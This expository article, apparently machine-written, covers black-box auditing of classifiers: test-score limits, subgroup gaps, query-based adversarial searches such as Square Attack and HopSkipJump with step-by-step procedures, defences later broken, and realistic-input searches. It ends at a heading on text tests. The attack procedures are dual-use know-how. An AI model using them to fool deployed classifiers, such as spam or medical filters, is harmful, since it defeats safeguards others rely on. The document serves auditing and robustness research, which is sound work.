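# Black-box auditing of classifiers with worst-case inputs and modified datasets

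## What a black-box audit tests, and what a test score leaves out

In a black-box audit of a classifier, the auditor chooses inputs and examines the outputs without looking inside the model. A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort X-rays by whether they show an enlarged heart, or job applications into "interview" and "reject". A language model counts as a classifier when someone uses it to make decisions of this kind. Developers usually report a classifier's quality as a single number, its score on a test set. People audit classifiers largely because a model can earn a high score and still fail badly on slightly changed inputs, on some groups of people, or wherever a cue it depends on is missing.

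### What the score estimates

To build a classifier, developers collect examples with known answers, called labels, and split them into two portions. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the outputs match most of the labels in the first portion. The developers then run the trained model on the second portion, which they kept out of training, and count how many outputs match the labels. The US defence research agency DARPA made this test a standard way to compare systems in the late 1980s, after AI researchers had repeatedly promised more than they delivered (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*).

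For a model f and n test cases, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, the test error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The test score is 1 minus this error. What people want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the whole population that supplied the test cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the first number stand in for the second: the test cases are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them.

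Common practice can violate the first condition. Developers often try many models on the same test set and keep the best one, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, points out that this reuse weakens the statistical guarantee. The second condition matters more to an auditor. A score describes performance only on inputs that arise in the same way as the test cases, which excludes images from a hospital with a different scanner and images that someone has altered on purpose. Even for the inputs it covers, the score gives only average performance.

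### A worked example

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 cases and the classifier gets 950 right. Fifty of the cases belong to one group, and the classifier gets only 20 of those right.

| | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 930 | 97.9% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The group makes up 5 percent of the test set, so if the classifier got every case in it wrong, the score would drop only from 95 to 93 percent. The group's 50 cases account for 30 of the 50 errors, so the classifier's accuracy is 40 percent on the group and 97.9 percent on the other cases. Fifty cases is a small sample, but a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the group's accuracy runs from 26 to 54 percent, far below 97.9 percent.

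Real models show gaps of this kind, though they can be harder to interpret. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. It was 87 percent accurate overall. When they grouped the images by recorded facts such as age, race and camera angle, no group fell below 80 percent. When they had a clustering algorithm form 15 groups instead, accuracy in the worst one was 61 percent. However, the images in that group mainly have in common that the model called nearly all of them positive, rather than that they show a particular kind of patient. The algorithm had access to the model's predictions when it formed the groups, so to some extent this group is just a collection of the model's false alarms.

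I find their overall figures more troubling.

Across the whole test set, the model found only 47 percent of the enlarged hearts and correctly answered "no" for 94 percent of the other images. Those numbers imply that about 15 percent of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 85 percent of the time.

### Average, subgroup and worst-case performance

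The test score measures average performance. Subgroup performance is the same average taken over a subset of the data whose members share some describable property. Worst-case performance is the model's performance on the input it handles worst within a stated set of allowed inputs. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) write worst-case performance as a requirement that an auditor can check: the largest loss over a set S of inputs must not exceed a tolerance η. A model fails if its loss exceeds η on even one input in S, so the result depends on which inputs S contains.

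Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation (a change that should leave the correct label as it was). It is an average over inputs, with each input scored by its worst case. If 600 of the 1,000 cases above passed, robust accuracy would be 60 percent and the test score would still be 95 percent.

An average also gives every mistake the same weight. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue that misreading a can on the road is not the same error for a driving system as misreading a pedestrian, and that a 1 percent error rate can hide severe faults. Subgroup figures have a similar weakness, because which group looks badly served can depend on the measure. In the X-ray study, the model was less accurate for Black patients than overall (83 percent against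 87), but it detected a larger share of their enlarged hearts (60 percent against 47) and raised more false alarms.

### Two senses of bias

Bias can mean unequal treatment of people, either because a decision depends on a protected attribute such as sex or race, or because errors affect one group more than others. Removing the attribute from the input does not guarantee equal treatment, since a proxy such as a postcode may carry much of the same information.

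In the other sense, bias is reliance on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but has no valid connection with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for the resulting decision rule, which does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) connects the idea with "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In medicine, doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a model can identify many collapsed lungs by detecting the drains but miss those that haven't been treated yet.

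Both senses can apply to a single result. Bissoto and colleagues note that differences in how well classifiers perform on X-rays of men and women often come from correlated factors, such as tubes and lines in the image. An auditor who compared only results by sex would find a real gap but could easily misidentify its cause.

### Levels of access

An auditor's access to the system limits which of these faults they can look for. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

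| Access | What the auditor can use | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chosen inputs and the resulting outputs | Test sets, hand-made attacks, automated searches that need only outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as certain activations | Searches guided by that information |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training |
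| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision |

Activations are the intermediate values a model computes on the way to an answer, and gradients measure how its output would change if an input or weight changed slightly. Authors draw the boundaries between access categories differently. Casper and colleagues class output probabilities as grey-box information, but a score returned with the answer fits the black-box category just as well, because seeing it requires no access to the model's internals. Cen and Alur use "white-box" more broadly, to include the training procedure and source code. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for an audit.

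### The parts of an audit and their origins

Every audit needs a source of inputs, a rule for the right answer, and an inference from the failures to a conclusion. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, illustrates all three. The inputs are normally records of past applicants. The rule compares selection rates across sex and race, without fixing a correct decision for any individual. Cen and Alur find a problem with the inference, because the city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" without naming the hypothesis under test. A significance test can reject the presumption that a tool complies but cannot confirm it.

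Much of this practice comes from software testing, where engineers write cases that probe a program's weak points instead of sampling its everyday use. Language researchers once worked in a similar way. In 1986, Giovanni Guida and Giancarlo Mauri proposed testing a system on many rewordings of one sentence alongside a random sample. Researchers later narrowed their testing to scores on held-out data, a change that Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute to the success of statistical methods in the 1990s.

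Social scientists developed a second technique to detect discrimination by people. They present an employer or landlord with applicants who match on everything relevant except, say, race, and compare the responses. In a well-known 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés and assigned the names at random. The method suits software even better than firms, because an auditor can repeat a query to a model thousands of times, whereas, as Cen and Alur observe, staff who know about an audit can misreport whom they would hire.

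The permutation test of feature importance comes from statistics, and Leo Breiman popularised it in 2001 with his work on random forests. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each case receives some other case's value, and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall indicates that the model was using that column. But shuffling can produce records that describe no possible person, and the correct answer for such a record is unclear.

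### The right answer for an altered input

In software engineering, the oracle problem is the lack of a practical way to verify a program's output, as *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines it. Elaine Weyuker described such programs as "non-testable" in 1982. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), one old remedy is to run several systems built to the same specification and treat disagreement as a sign of error, but this fails when the systems make the same mistake.

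An altered input has no label of its own, unlike the inputs in an ordinary test set, which people have already labelled. The usual solution, which *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states formally, is to keep the change small and assume that the original label still applies.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how that assumption fails. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87 percent of test images, to keep its answer if no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made images by hand that stayed within that limit but that people read as a different digit. The model agreed with the people on only 12 percent of these images, because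 its answer stayed the same when it should have changed. The images were constructed deliberately, so the 12 percent figure does not indicate how often an ordinary perturbation changes a label.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect measure of similarity is as hard as solving the original classification task. Under such a measure, any two inputs with the same label would be closer than any two with different labels, so an auditor could classify every new input correctly by finding its nearest labelled example.

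How often labels change depends heavily on the images and the tool. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to judge images that five programs had generated to make classifiers fail. Among the recognisable pictures of house numbers, only 38 percent on average still showed the original digit. For ImageNet photographs, at least 83 percent kept their label with every tool tested, on samples of 20 images or fewer. Human raters found that 1 in 300 images from a later generator, *DILLEMA* (2025), had lost its label.

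The last two results have different denominators. The 300 images were a random sample of everything the tool produced, while Riccio and Tonella's raters saw only images that the classifier had apparently got wrong. Suppose an auditor alters 1,000 inputs and the true label changes in 10. A good classifier gives the new correct label for those 10 and makes real errors on 10 of the others. Using the original labels, the auditor counts 20 failures, half of which are correct answers. A better classifier makes fewer real errors, so false alarms can make up a larger share of its counted failures.

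Metamorphic testing needs no labels because it checks how a model's answers to two related inputs compare. If one sentence paraphrases another, both should receive the same class, and when they do not, at least one answer is wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 such rules to three language models in about 560,000 tests, and the models broke the rules 18 percent of the time. The researchers checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62 percent to be real faults. Because they sampled evenly across rules, models and tasks, that figure does not estimate the share of real faults among all violations. Most false alarms came from the change made to the input, as when a program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul". A model can also satisfy a rule when its original answer is wrong, which happened in about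 a quarter of the tests.

An auditor can also filter the altered inputs before counting failures. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, deleted influential words from film reviews and found that 17.57 percent of the deletions changed one classifier's verdict. Only 1.71 percent of the deletions both changed the verdict and passed automatic checks that the meaning had survived and the sentence still read naturally. The true failure rate probably lies between the two. Human annotators agreed with the meaning check on almost 95 percent of the variants it accepted, but they also judged many of the rejected ones to be valid. Across all the tasks, they judged that 74 percent of such deletions kept the original label but only 44 percent read fluently. Whether a clumsy sentence with an unchanged meaning is a fair test depends on the inputs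 the classifier will receive in use.

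## Experiments that search for the smallest change that causes an error

If a small enough change to an input doesn't affect its correct label, an auditor can treat the search for errors as an optimisation problem. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with image classifiers, because an image is already a list of numbers and the size of a change is easy to measure.

### The search as an optimisation problem

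A classifier of this kind gives every class k a score fₖ(x) and answers with the highest-scoring class. Take an image x made of d brightness values between 0 and 1, which the model correctly assigns to class y. A perturbation δ is adversarial if it satisfies three conditions:

arg maxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The search looks for a changed image that the classifier gets wrong, where the change is no larger than a bound ε and the result is still a valid image. The size of the change is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each value may move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

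The auditor can fix the bound and look for the worst input inside it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The margin, L = maxₖ≠ᵧ fₖ − fᵧ, is a useful loss for this search because it rises as a wrong class's score approaches the correct class's score, and turns positive when the wrong class scores higher. A loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise can't guide the search because it stays at 0 until the search succeeds.

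Alternatively, the auditor can leave the bound open and look for the nearest error:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to arg maxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y.

An image has an adversarial perturbation within ε exactly when r(x) ≤ ε, so both versions lead to the same definition of robust accuracy. For n test images,

RA(ε) = (1/n) × (number of images that the model gets right and for which r(xᵢ) > ε).

A classifier's accuracy under worst-case changes of size up to ε equals its ordinary test accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows. A fixed-bound search estimates this accuracy at one value of ε, while a minimum-distance search estimates it at every value.

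Someone with white-box access would normally use projected gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with each brightness value, moves the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss, clips it back inside the bound, and repeats these steps perhaps a hundred times. A black-box auditor has no access to gradients and must use queries instead.

### Searching with scores

If the model returns its scores, the auditor can estimate the gradient by finite differences. They query the image, change it by a small amount h in some direction u, query it again, and compute

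[L(x + hu) − L(x)] / h,

which approximates the slope of the loss in that direction. Doing this for every value separately is hopeless on large photographs. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values in three colour channels, so a single gradient would cost more than 150,000 queries. Practical methods sample random directions instead and average them, weighted by their slopes. Some also change whole tiles of the image together, so that there are fewer directions to explore.

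*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. The search first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down by the full ε. At each later step, it picks a square at a random position and resets the pixels inside it to +ε or −ε from their original values, with one random sign per colour channel. It then queries the classifier once for the new loss and keeps the square only if the margin has moved towards an error. The search stops at the first wrong answer. The squares start at 5 percent of the image's area, about 50 pixels across on a 224-pixel image, and shrink on a fixed schedule.

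The method is efficient largely because it changes square patches of pixels. Image networks of this type apply small square filters across the picture, and a square patch fully covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. When the researchers scattered the same number of altered pixels at random, the average number of queries needed on one network rose from 73 to 339.

Square Attack needed far fewer queries than Bandits, a method based on estimated gradients. On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, and with ε = 0.05, Square Attack needed an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries against three ordinarily trained networks, while Bandits needed 957, 727 and 394. On the weakest network, Square Attack's median was one query, so the initial stripes alone caused an error for at least half of the images.

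Models trained to resist such changes take far more queries to test. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two well-known robust models for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, allowing 20,000 queries per run and 50 runs per image, or up to a million queries per image. Their attack reduced one model's robust accuracy to 88.25 percent, almost matching the 88.13 percent reached by the best white-box attack. It reduced the other's to 92.58 percent, lower than the best white-box result of 93.33 percent.

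A perturbation can be small in area and still easy to see. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) drew thin opaque rectangles on ImageNet photographs, covering a nominal 1 percent of the area. With at most 5,000 queries per image, they changed the answers of three standard networks on 90 to 100 percent of images. The average number of queries ranged from 231 to 1,045, counting each failure as 5,000. The 1 percent is looser than an ε bound. The method switches from adding strokes to adjusting them when the average coverage over a batch of images reaches 1 percent, and a single image can end up with more.

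### Searching with labels alone

Many systems return only a label. Near a correctly classified image, almost every query then gives the same answer, and a search that starts there has nothing to follow. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from an error and work back towards the original image:

1. Blend the image with random noise, increasing the noise until the model gets it wrong.
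2. Bisect the line between this point and the original. Query the midpoint, keep the half with a wrong answer at one end and a right answer at the other, and repeat until the wrong end lies almost on the decision boundary, where the answer changes.
3. From there, make about 100 tiny random moves and query each one. Add up the moves that gave a wrong answer, subtract those that gave a right one, and correct for any imbalance between the two. The result points approximately at right angles to the boundary, into the region of errors.
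4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the answer is wrong.
5. Return to step 2 and bisect towards the original again.

Each round should end closer to the original image than the last. The third step works because a smooth boundary looks flat from close up, so whether a tiny move crosses it depends on how directly the move points towards the other side. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected direction approaches the true one as the moves shrink.

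The third step uses most of the queries. The number of random moves grows with the square root of the round number, to reduce noise as the search closes in, while a bisection takes only about 26 queries on an ImageNet photograph. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows roughly five rounds. The table compares results on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network design, and measures the size of a change by the largest shift in any brightness value.

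| Search | Output used | Queries per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Scores | 727 on average | Error within 0.05 for 98.6% of images |
| Square Attack | Scores | 73 on average | Error within 0.05 for all images |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 1,000 | Median distance 0.057 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 5,000 | Median distance 0.017 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 20,000 | Median distance 0.007 |

The comparison is rough because the averages for the score-based searches exclude failures and the two studies used different images. Still, label-only searching took about 1,000 queries to bring half the images near the distance that Square Attack reached for all of its images with an average of 73 queries.

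Testing a whole dataset this way is slow. Chen and colleagues capped their searches at 25,000 queries per image and noted that Google's image service then accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, a search that reaches the cap takes about 14 minutes, and 1,000 such searches take nearly ten days.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of queries. Sign-OPT, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, measures the distance from the image to the boundary along one direction, then tests about 200 slightly different directions to see which shorten it. Each test takes one query, because if the model still errs at the old distance along the new direction, the boundary there must be closer. RayS does not estimate slopes. It moves every value in the image up or down by the same amount, flips the signs of these changes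 in large blocks and then in smaller ones, and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer.

Liu and colleagues aim to use fewer than 100 queries. A poor first direction can use up most of them, so they derive that direction from the image's frequency pattern, which requires no queries. To explain why such crude searches work at all, they point to earlier experiments in which getting the sign right for the most influential 20 to 30 percent of values was enough to fool a model more than 70 percent of the time.

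Searching for one particular wrong answer is harder than searching for any wrong answer, and much of the difficulty comes at the start. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the difference between two ImageNet photographs to choose whether to move each pixel value up or down, then followed that direction as far as it went. The direction reached the wanted class 10 percent of the time when the second photograph belonged to that class, compared with 0.5 percent when the photograph was unrelated. Their method tests many varied directions with one query each before refining any, and it had the highest success rate of the six methods they compared at every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries.

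In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) searched over a compressed code for the image instead of its pixels. After 5,000 queries, their altered images scored above 0.99 on a structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. Recent label-only methods therefore start from better points and make less visible changes, but a thorough search still takes thousands of queries per image.

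### Why a failed search proves little

Anyone can check a successful search with one query, by submitting the altered image and confirming that the model misclassifies it. A failed search produces no image to check, and it may have failed because the model has no error within the bound, or because the search ran out of queries or got stuck. Even with exact gradients, the convergence proof for HopSkipJump guarantees only that the search approaches a point where small moves stop helping, and the boundary may pass closer to the image somewhere else.

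Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure for the tested images, provided the original labels still apply to the altered versions. Further searching can lower the measured figure but never raise it. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly and a search finds adversarial perturbations for 350 of those. The auditor reports a robust accuracy of 60 percent. If a second search finds perturbations for 100 of the remaining 600, the figure drops to 50 percent, although the model hasn't changed.

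A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof about the model, which normally requires access to its weights. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested one MNIST model that came with such a proof. The developers' own attack had left the model with 96.38 percent robust accuracy. Croce and Hein's searches lowered that to 93.96 percent, and the proof guaranteed at least 93.32 percent. The true figure is therefore known to within a point, and the original estimate was at least 2.4 points too high. Most models have no useful lower bound, and estimates of their robust accuracy have sometimes been wrong by much more.

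### Defences that fell to better tests

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless. Gradient-based searches then failed, even though inputs that caused errors still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

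One defence encoded each brightness value as a series of zeros and ones. A slight change in brightness usually leaves this encoding unchanged, so the gradient carries no information. Combined with adversarial training, in which developers train the model on worst-case inputs generated during training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 80 percent on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues attacked the unaltered model using gradients computed through a smooth substitute for the encoding, which reduced accuracy to 30 percent. A model with adversarial training alone kept 47 percent accuracy under their attack, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

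Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers reported 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged the gradient over many random resizings reduced its accuracy to zero.

In the staircase defence's own evaluation, adversarial images made on a different model cut its accuracy to 67 percent, while the attack with full access cut it only to 80 percent. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so if the outsider does better, the full-access search must be malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of obfuscated gradients, and say that the signs may not cover every case. Other researchers still began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof of robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False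 Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice, because some defences that add random noise to the network obstruct gradients in ways that the list misses.

Croce and Hein wanted a test that didn't depend on each team attacking its own defence well. Their AutoAttack runs four searches with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Three use gradients, and the fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries. They applied it to 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. One MNIST model fell from 64.25 percent to zero. For the remaining model, the result was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which its developers had obtained with an attack that needed much more computation. All nine randomised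 models also scored lower than reported.

The results for individual defences show why a mixture of searches is needed. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at bounds of about 8/255, for defences from teams led by Madry, Atzmon, Xiao, Pang and Chan. The gradient column gives results for one of the three gradient searches, run with the standard training loss.

| Defence | Reported | Gradient search | Square Attack | All four searches |
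|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 47.0% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon | 43.2% | 79.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 40.0% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan | 15.5% | 2.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

In the Atzmon model, the scores are so large that the computer rounds most of the gradient to zero. The gradient search therefore barely moves and leaves robust accuracy at 79.7 percent, close to the model's ordinary test accuracy of 81.3 percent. Croce and Hein made the search work again by dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of the model's answers. Square Attack works without this rescaling because it makes a large change to the input and checks whether the scores moved. On the Xiao model, Square Attack found more errors than any of the three gradient searches.

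A label-only search depends even less on the scores, since rescaling them doesn't move the decision boundary. But querying a model is not enough to get around a hidden gradient. Finite differences estimate the same slope, so they also fail in flat regions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST model with an ℓ₂ bound of 2.5, where gradient searches were known to perform poorly. Robust accuracy was 36 percent after a hundred restarts of projected gradient descent and 2.4 percent after one run of Square Attack. It was 94.9 percent after SignHunter, another query-based search, because SignHunter only tries perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount.

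The Chan model is the example I would show to anyone relying on queries alone.

Its real robust accuracy is at most 0.3 percent, but an auditor who ran only Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image, would have reported 71 percent. On the Madry model, where gradients work normally, the same search overstates robust accuracy by 9 percentage points. Query-based searches are good at exposing defences that only hide gradients, but when they fail to find an error, that is no stronger evidence of robustness than a failure by any other search.

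### Current figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its maintainers restrict which kinds of model can enter, because defences outside their rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, in case developers have tuned their models to survive AutoAttack. They aim to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

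*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the best has a test score of 93.6 percent and a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent. This is far above the Madry model's 44 percent, but about a fifth of the images the best model gets right still have a known error within the bound. The average robust accuracy of all 98 models is 53.44 percent. Averages are lower on harder tasks, at 32.12 percent for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 46.69 percent for ImageNet, even though the ImageNet bound is only 4/255.

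Robust models make fewer errors under attack but more on unaltered images. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models where Bunzel could find a published score for exactly the same architecture with ordinary training, the robust version scored 7.9 points lower on unaltered images on average.

Each of these percentages applies to one norm and one bound, and means little without them. One MNIST model kept 88 percent robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, the type of change it was trained to resist. The model that kept 2.4 percent in the ℓ₂ test above comes from the same adversarial training work. Across ten models, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms.

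### Errors that exist and errors that occur

These experiments show that most image classifiers, including the best-defended ones, misclassify some inputs that are very close to images they classify correctly. Each error is a concrete input that anyone can resubmit. The experiments don't measure how often the model will receive such inputs. Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure whether only one of an enormous number of perturbations causes an error or half of them do.

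The errors these searches find are usually rare among random perturbations. Athalye and colleagues advise that if 100,000 random perturbations turn up an error that a gradient search missed, something is wrong with the gradient search, because random sampling should not do better. In *PRBench* (2025), one CIFAR-100 network trained on worst-case inputs had a robust accuracy of 24 to 28 percent, depending on the attack. Its probabilistic robustness, which measures how reliably the network keeps its answer under random perturbations, was between 90 and 99 percent, depending on the size of the perturbations.

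The relevant measure depends on who chooses the inputs. A spammer trying to get an image past a filter can search for changes that cause an error and needs only one that works, so robust accuracy is the relevant measure, though an optimistic one. Nobody searches for the worst version of a hospital's X-rays, so the error rate there depends on the changes that scanners and patients actually produce. Random pixel noise may represent those changes as poorly as the worst case does. To estimate the error rate, an auditor needs a sample of the images the hospital will take.

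## Experiments that search for realistic inputs on which the model fails

Auditors can search among inputs that could plausibly occur in use, such as a lamp seen from an odd angle or a sentence that a customer might type, instead of altering pixels. These inputs can look very different from anything in the test set, so the auditor can't justify the expected answer by saying that the input is only a slight change from a test example.

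### Searching over scenes

With computer-generated images, the auditor knows the right answer because they chose the object. Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, described each image by a 3D object z and a set of viewing conditions s, and used rendering software g to turn the two into a picture. Their program, the adversarial examiner, looks for the conditions under which the classifier does worst on each object. It aims to estimate

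E = (1/N) Σ maxₛ L(f(g(zᵢ, s)), y(zᵢ)),

where s ranges over a fixed set of allowed conditions. An ordinary test would average over the conditions instead of taking the maximum.

Twelve numbers describe the conditions: the sun's brightness and three angles, the brightness, distance and position of a lamp, and the distance, position and rotation of the camera. Shu and colleagues fixed the sun's angles at random and let the program search the other nine numbers, as follows:

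1. Choose a value for each number, within set limits.
2. Render the object under those conditions and query the classifier.
3. Record the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.
4. Use the results so far to choose new values, and repeat.

They tried two methods for the last step. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries the conditions where the loss could plausibly be highest. With reinforcement learning, a small network draws the nine values one after another, and training makes it more likely to draw values that led to high losses. The objects came from ShapeNet, a library with 55 classes. The table gives the average probability on the correct class for two image networks.

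| Classifier | Search method | At the start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

These figures are probabilities, not accuracies. The gap between average and worst case is still striking, because Shu and colleagues used only the one object per class on which the classifier was most confident. The two methods also give widely different results after 500 steps, so the measured worst case depends on the search, as it does with pixel changes. Shu and colleagues average the loss at the final step, even if an earlier step produced a worse scene.

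To check that the search finds real weaknesses, they planted one by training a classifier only on views within 30 degrees of horizontal. They then ran the search on a can. The errors the search found fell into two large clusters, views from above and views from below.

Some of the other failures may be unfair to count against the model. It did badly on barrels and bowls, which Shu and colleagues point out look very similar from underneath. They require that people could still name the object under every allowed condition, but they allow the camera to go directly below it, where a person might also struggle.

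### Finding confident errors with few labels

Often the auditor has a large pool of real inputs but no labels for them, and an expert has time to label perhaps 50. Labelling a random 50 gives an estimate of accuracy but may reveal few errors. Labelling the 50 inputs with the least confident predictions reveals more, but the low confidence was already a reason to doubt those predictions. The serious mistakes are often those the model makes with high confidence.

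Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, used perturbation search to decide which images to label. For every image in the pool, they searched for a small change that flipped the model's prediction, using only the model's answers. They then fitted a curve that predicts the size of this change from the model's confidence. An image's adversarial distance is the size of the change it needed minus the size the curve predicts. An expert labels the images with the lowest distances first, since their predictions flip more easily than the model's confidence suggests.

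They judged the results against the number of errors that the confidence scores already imply. If p is the model's confidence in a prediction, the discovery ratio for a set of labelled images is

(number of errors found) / Σ(1 − p).

Fifty predictions at 90 percent confidence should include five errors, so finding ten would give a ratio of found to expected errors of 2. A ratio near 1 means the search found about as many errors as the confidence scores already implied.

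In one experiment, Bennette and colleagues trained a classifier on cats and dogs after removing the black cats from the training data. They adjusted its confidence scores to match its accuracy on separate data, then ran each search on 1,000 random pools of 2,000 images, using only images that the model called cats with more than 65 percent confidence. After 20 labels, their search had found on average about four times the expected number of errors, and after 50 labels the ratio was lower but still above 2. Random sampling had found almost exactly the expected number after 20 labels. The errors were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits the lack of black cats in the training data.

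On photographs of faces, random sampling alone gave a ratio of nearly 2 because the model was overconfident on the test images in general. A high ratio therefore can't be credited to the search without comparing it to the ratio from random sampling.

Each error found this way is a real, unaltered image with a human label. The perturbation only determines the order in which images are labelled, so it doesn't matter if the altered image looks strange. However, the method requires many queries to reduce the number of labels needed. At 1,000 queries per image, ranking a pool of 2,000 images would take two million queries.

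The original method works only on images. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extends it to any numerical data by training a substitute network to imitate the classifier's confidence scores on 50,000 made-up inputs, then using the substitute's gradients to find the changes. For a classifier of speech sounds, the ratio quickly reached about 2 and stayed there. For a classifier of film-related sentences, it stayed near 1, as it should for a classifier that showed little overconfidence. Bennette and colleagues used three datasets, all with few features, and expect the substitute to work less well on data with many. They did not test classifiers with defences against adversarial changes.

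### Test suites for text

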